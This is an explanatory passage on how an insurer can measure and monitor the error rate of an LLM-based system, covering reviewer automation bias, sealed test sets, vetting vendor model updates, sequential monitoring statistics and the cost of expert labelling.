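Suppose the insurer asks staff to review the system's answers about scanned documents instead of writing their own. If the system gets 30% of answers wrong, and reviewers miss 30% of those errors and introduce errors into 1% of the correct answers, the final error rate is 30% × 30% + 70% × 1% = 9.7%. Staff who write their own answers get 5% wrong, so reviewing would save time but nearly double the error rate.

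Reviewers may miss more errors as the system improves, because they get used to approving its drafts. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the obstacles to human oversight in hospitals. The paper also warns that staff can lose skills they no longer use, which makes it hard to switch off a failing system. It recommends that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI.

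The insurer can measure the share of errors its reviewers miss by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and stopping them before they reach customers. These should contain the kinds of errors the system makes, at roughly the usual rate. A queue full of obvious mistakes would make reviewers unusually alert, so the insurer would underestimate the share they normally miss.

### How a test set wears out

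Between the early sample and the final test, the insurer will try to improve the system, most often by rewriting its instructions. It has to test each change, because instructions that look sensible can make results worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tried five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. One task was to answer from documents with proper citations. When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, one model went from passing 26 of the 30 cases on that task to passing 9. Another task was to extract specific facts from a text, and there stricter instructions about the output format helped both models. The models are old, and Commey reached 30 cases by expanding a smaller handwritten set, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about how a current system would behave. But an insurer that had tested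 only the extraction task might have adopted a change that made results on another task worse.

Testing many versions of a system on the same questions can make the best one look more accurate than it is. Suppose the insurer tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 400 questions, and all 20 have a true error rate of 5.7%. If half the random variation in the results comes from the system's changing answers, the best version will typically show an error rate of about 4.2%. The apparent reduction of 300 wrong answers a month is due to luck, and the version's error rate on new questions would still be 5.7%. The effect is worse if staff write a rule for each failed case, because the system then passes those cases without necessarily handling similar ones any better.

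This risk is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Marks reports that NIST discusses the law in its draft.

To avoid this problem, the insurer draws two random samples from the same list at the start, one as a development set and the other as a sealed test set. The people who improve the system may use the development set as often as they like, but they don't see the questions in the sealed set. When they have finished, someone else runs the frozen system on the sealed set once. If the system fails and the team studies the errors, that set becomes a development set and the next attempt needs a new sealed set. Public benchmarks are hard to replace, but the insurer receives 20,000 new questions a month, so the only work in replacing a sealed set is the marking.

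The 2025 AssetOpsBench contest described earlier had a similar design. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* reports that each team had 50 attempts, scored on 11 public tasks. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks. The mean planning score fell from 54.0 on the public tasks to 42.7 on the hidden ones. The mean score for carrying out the tasks barely changed, from 54.6 to 53.2, but individual results changed a great deal. The team that led on the public tasks fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two others rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

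The drop in planning scores can't be attributed to tuning alone, because the hidden tasks involved types of equipment absent from the public ones. There were also only 11 tasks, each worth about 9 points, so the leader's drop amounts to three tasks. The insurer's two samples, however, would come from the same list, so apart from chance, a higher error rate on the sealed set would show how far its team had tuned the system to the development set.

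### Accepting a model update

A passing result applies only to the version the insurer tested, and the vendor can replace the model without asking. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li point out in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that developers can change a hosted model without changing the interface customers use. They cite Anthropic's August 2025 account of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in this way, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests.

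Chishti and colleagues propose that the deployer treat an update like any other change in the software it depends on. The deployer would write a "production contract" with a measurable requirement for each kind of risk, test each kind separately, and hold back any update that misses a requirement. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format every output correctly and commit no security violations. Separate requirements prevent an overall improvement from hiding a new fault in one area.

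The researchers tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins mostly stayed stable across versions, while output for tasks with a strict format changed more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The cause could be a silent update or ordinary variation between runs, and the trial was too small to tell which. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition and say that nobody has yet worked out how to set them properly. The insurer can use its pass mark and interval to set its own.

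The insurer's collection of hard cases can serve as a regression set, a fixed test for catching new faults. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* has the deployer rerun such a set whenever the model, the instructions, the document search or a large part of the document collection changes. *RADE* (2026) pairs the regression set with a fresh one, since a system can pass old cases and still fail on new kinds of question. *RADE* also tracks the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a handover. This measure needs no labels, but it misses a right answer that turns into a wrong one.

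Calibrated settings also need renewing when the model changes. In a test in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a smaller model replaced a larger one. The new model's miss rate was 9.9% when it was calibrated on fresh data, just within the 10% target, but 16.4% when the old model's scores were reused. If the insurer hands over answers when the system's confidence falls below some level, it should choose that level again after each update.

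To find out whether an update makes more errors, the insurer can label only the cases on which the two versions disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, applies the logic of a paired comparison, since cases with identical answers add nothing to the difference between the error rates:

change in error rate = share that only the new version gets wrong − share that only the old version gets wrong

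An update can't change the error rate by more than the share of cases on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose an insurer runs a new version on a month's 5,000 claims calculations and it gives a different amount in 150 of them, or 3%. Staff work out the right amount for those 150. If only the new version is wrong in 60, only the old one is wrong in 40, and both are wrong in 50, the update adds 20 errors and raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. A random sample of 400 calculations would have included only about 12 of the 150.

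In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels, because the old and new versions disagreed so rarely that any change in error rate had to be within the permitted limit. When labels were needed, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling random cases. The tests used classifiers, including language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters trained to choose from a fixed set of labels.

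The guarantee does not apply to free text that a person or a model grader has to judge. Two coverage letters can give the same decision in different words, or opposite decisions in nearly the same words. If the insurer compared only the decisions, covered or not covered, it would miss a wrong deadline elsewhere in the letter. It needs a new sealed sample for everything that can't be reduced to a number or a fixed choice.

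### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The insurer also has to keep testing between updates. If it marks 400 random answers a month, it can see whether the error rate has risen, though some of the rises it sees will be due to chance.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at many groups at once does. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46% over 12 independent monthly checks and 93% over 52 weekly ones. Repeatedly checking a growing sample has a similar effect. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a simulation of six equally good models in which the results were checked 200 times. Ordinary tests at a 5% level wrongly ranked some models above others in 30% to 51% of runs, while a test designed for repeated checks did so in 1.6%.

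Such a test can use a running score that starts at 1. After each randomly chosen answer, the insurer multiplies the score by 1.71 if the answer is wrong and by 0.946 if it is right, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 7%, the average multiplier is 0.07 × 1.71 + 0.93 × 0.946 ≈ 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however often the insurer checks it.

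These multipliers are suited to detecting a rise in the error rate from 7% to 12%, since 1.71 is 12/7 and 0.946 is 88/93. If the true rate is 12%, the score takes about 190 answers on average to reach 20, or two weeks of marking. If the true rate is 10%, it takes about 720 answers, or nearly two months.

The score also shrinks while the system is doing well, and after a good year it would be so close to zero that a real problem would take many months to show. The insurer can restart the score every quarter and sound the alarm when it reaches 80 instead of 20. The four quarters together then have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a rise in the error rate to 12% at the start of a quarter still takes only about 270 answers to detect.

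### Monitoring with a grader and a few labels

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) defines it as a series of ranges that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The insurer can therefore check the results after every batch without exceeding its chosen false-alarm rate, but the range at any single check is wider than an ordinary interval. The paper's free software library, GLIDE, raises an alarm when the lower end of the range passes a limit set in advance.

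Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such a sequence with prediction-powered inference, which corrects a grader's verdicts with a few human labels. The monitor works like this:

1. Before launch, estimate the error rate under normal conditions and calculate an upper bound for it.
2. At each step after launch, collect a few labelled answers and a larger number that only the grader has marked, and combine them into an estimate.
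3. Average the estimates since launch and calculate a lower bound that remains valid at every step.
4. Raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before launch plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

A bad grader delays the alarm but doesn't raise the chance of a false one, as long as the monitor sets the grader's weight at each step using only earlier data. A monitor that uses only the grader's verdicts lacks this protection, because a new version of the grader could look like a change in the system. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for distinguishing a change in the grader from a change in the system.

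Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on a small language model that answered questions from public benchmarks. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers, and from step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a version that used only the labels. The grader therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. Better graders helped more, and with a fixed weight the average time to alarm fell from 528 steps with the weakest grader to 461 with GPT-4.1.

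The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further. A bigger drawback for the insurer is that the method averages the error rate since launch. If the insurer's system ran at 4.4% for a year and then jumped to 10%, the average would take more than ten months to pass 7%. The insurer would have to restart the average regularly, as with the betting score, and divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

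### Signals that stay normal while accuracy falls

Labeling is expensive, so an organization may want to monitor something that software can calculate for every answer, such as whether the text is coherent or whether the system gives the same answer when asked again. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) tested whether such signals warn of a loss of accuracy. Models tracked budgets, stock and similar records through 100-turn conversations and had to give one exact answer at each turn.

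The results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over 30 conversations, were:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of repeated explanations | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Logical coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The model's explanations became more alike as its answers got worse. Agreement between repeated answers fell slowly, and only after the model had lost most of its accuracy. A model that has the wrong stock level can reason from it coherently and reach the same wrong answer each time, and none of these measures compares that answer with the facts.

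GPT-4o-mini and the two other models in this experiment are much less capable than current models, which may keep track of much longer conversations. When Şenol gave the models a correct summary of the records at each turn instead of the whole conversation, accuracy stayed at 0.65 to 0.71 after turn 20. The insurer could similarly supply the customer's current policy and claim data with every question, so the system doesn't have to reconstruct them from the chat.

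Şenol also simulated how far accuracy must fall before a monitor that has the correct answers detects the drop. The monitor reliably detected only drops of about 50 points with one conversation, but detected drops of 10 points when 18 conversations were pooled. Kellogg and colleagues recommend pooling across tasks as well. In their example, a hospital's discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each show only a few omissions, and staff can see the common cause, overly long input, only when they put the three together. The insurer could pool errors from its chatbot with those from any other product that uses the same model.

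### A budget in cases and expert hours

Most of an evaluation's cost is the time of people who know the right answer. The insurer's plan might look like this, assuming an ordinary verdict takes five minutes and a difficult one takes ten.

| Work before launch | Verdicts | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read early answers and draft the marking guide | 100 | 17 |
| Two people mark the same 200 answers to test the guide | 400 | 33 |
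| Mark past staff answers to find the staff error rate | 400 | 33 |
| Mark 200 development cases in three rounds of improvements | 600 | 50 |
| Mark the sealed test set | 800 | 67 |
| Recheck the errors found and some of the passed answers | 120 | 20 |
| Total | 2,420 | 220 |

That is five and a half weeks of work for one person. After launch, marking 400 answers takes another 33 hours each month, and marking the 150 claims calculations changed by an update takes about 13 hours. If each verdict took 15 minutes, as it might for a legal opinion, the ordinary marking would take three times as long.

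At $50 an hour, the work before launch costs $11,000. The system saves $3 on each of 19,000 answers a month, or $57,000, so the test would pay for itself if it prevented even a short launch of a bad system. Merad and colleagues put a model grader's verdict at cents and expert review in healthcare, law and finance at several dollars a case, which fits the insurer's $4.17 for an ordinary verdict. Commey's rough figure for human evaluation, $1 or more a case, would be too low for the insurer.

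A smaller organization might have only 40 hours. It could spend 10 on reading 60 early answers and 30 on marking 360 sealed ones. With a pass mark of a 7% error rate, it could allow 15 errors, and a system with a true error rate of 4.4% would have slightly less than an even chance of passing. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a set that a team reruns after every change, and at least 100 for an early system. Such sets can reveal a large fault, such as the fall from 26 passes to 9, but are too small to show that an error rate is a percentage point or two below a limit. With so few hours, the organization would do better to let the system handle only its easiest kind of question, where the error rate is furthest below the pass mark, and extend its use as the monthly samples add up.
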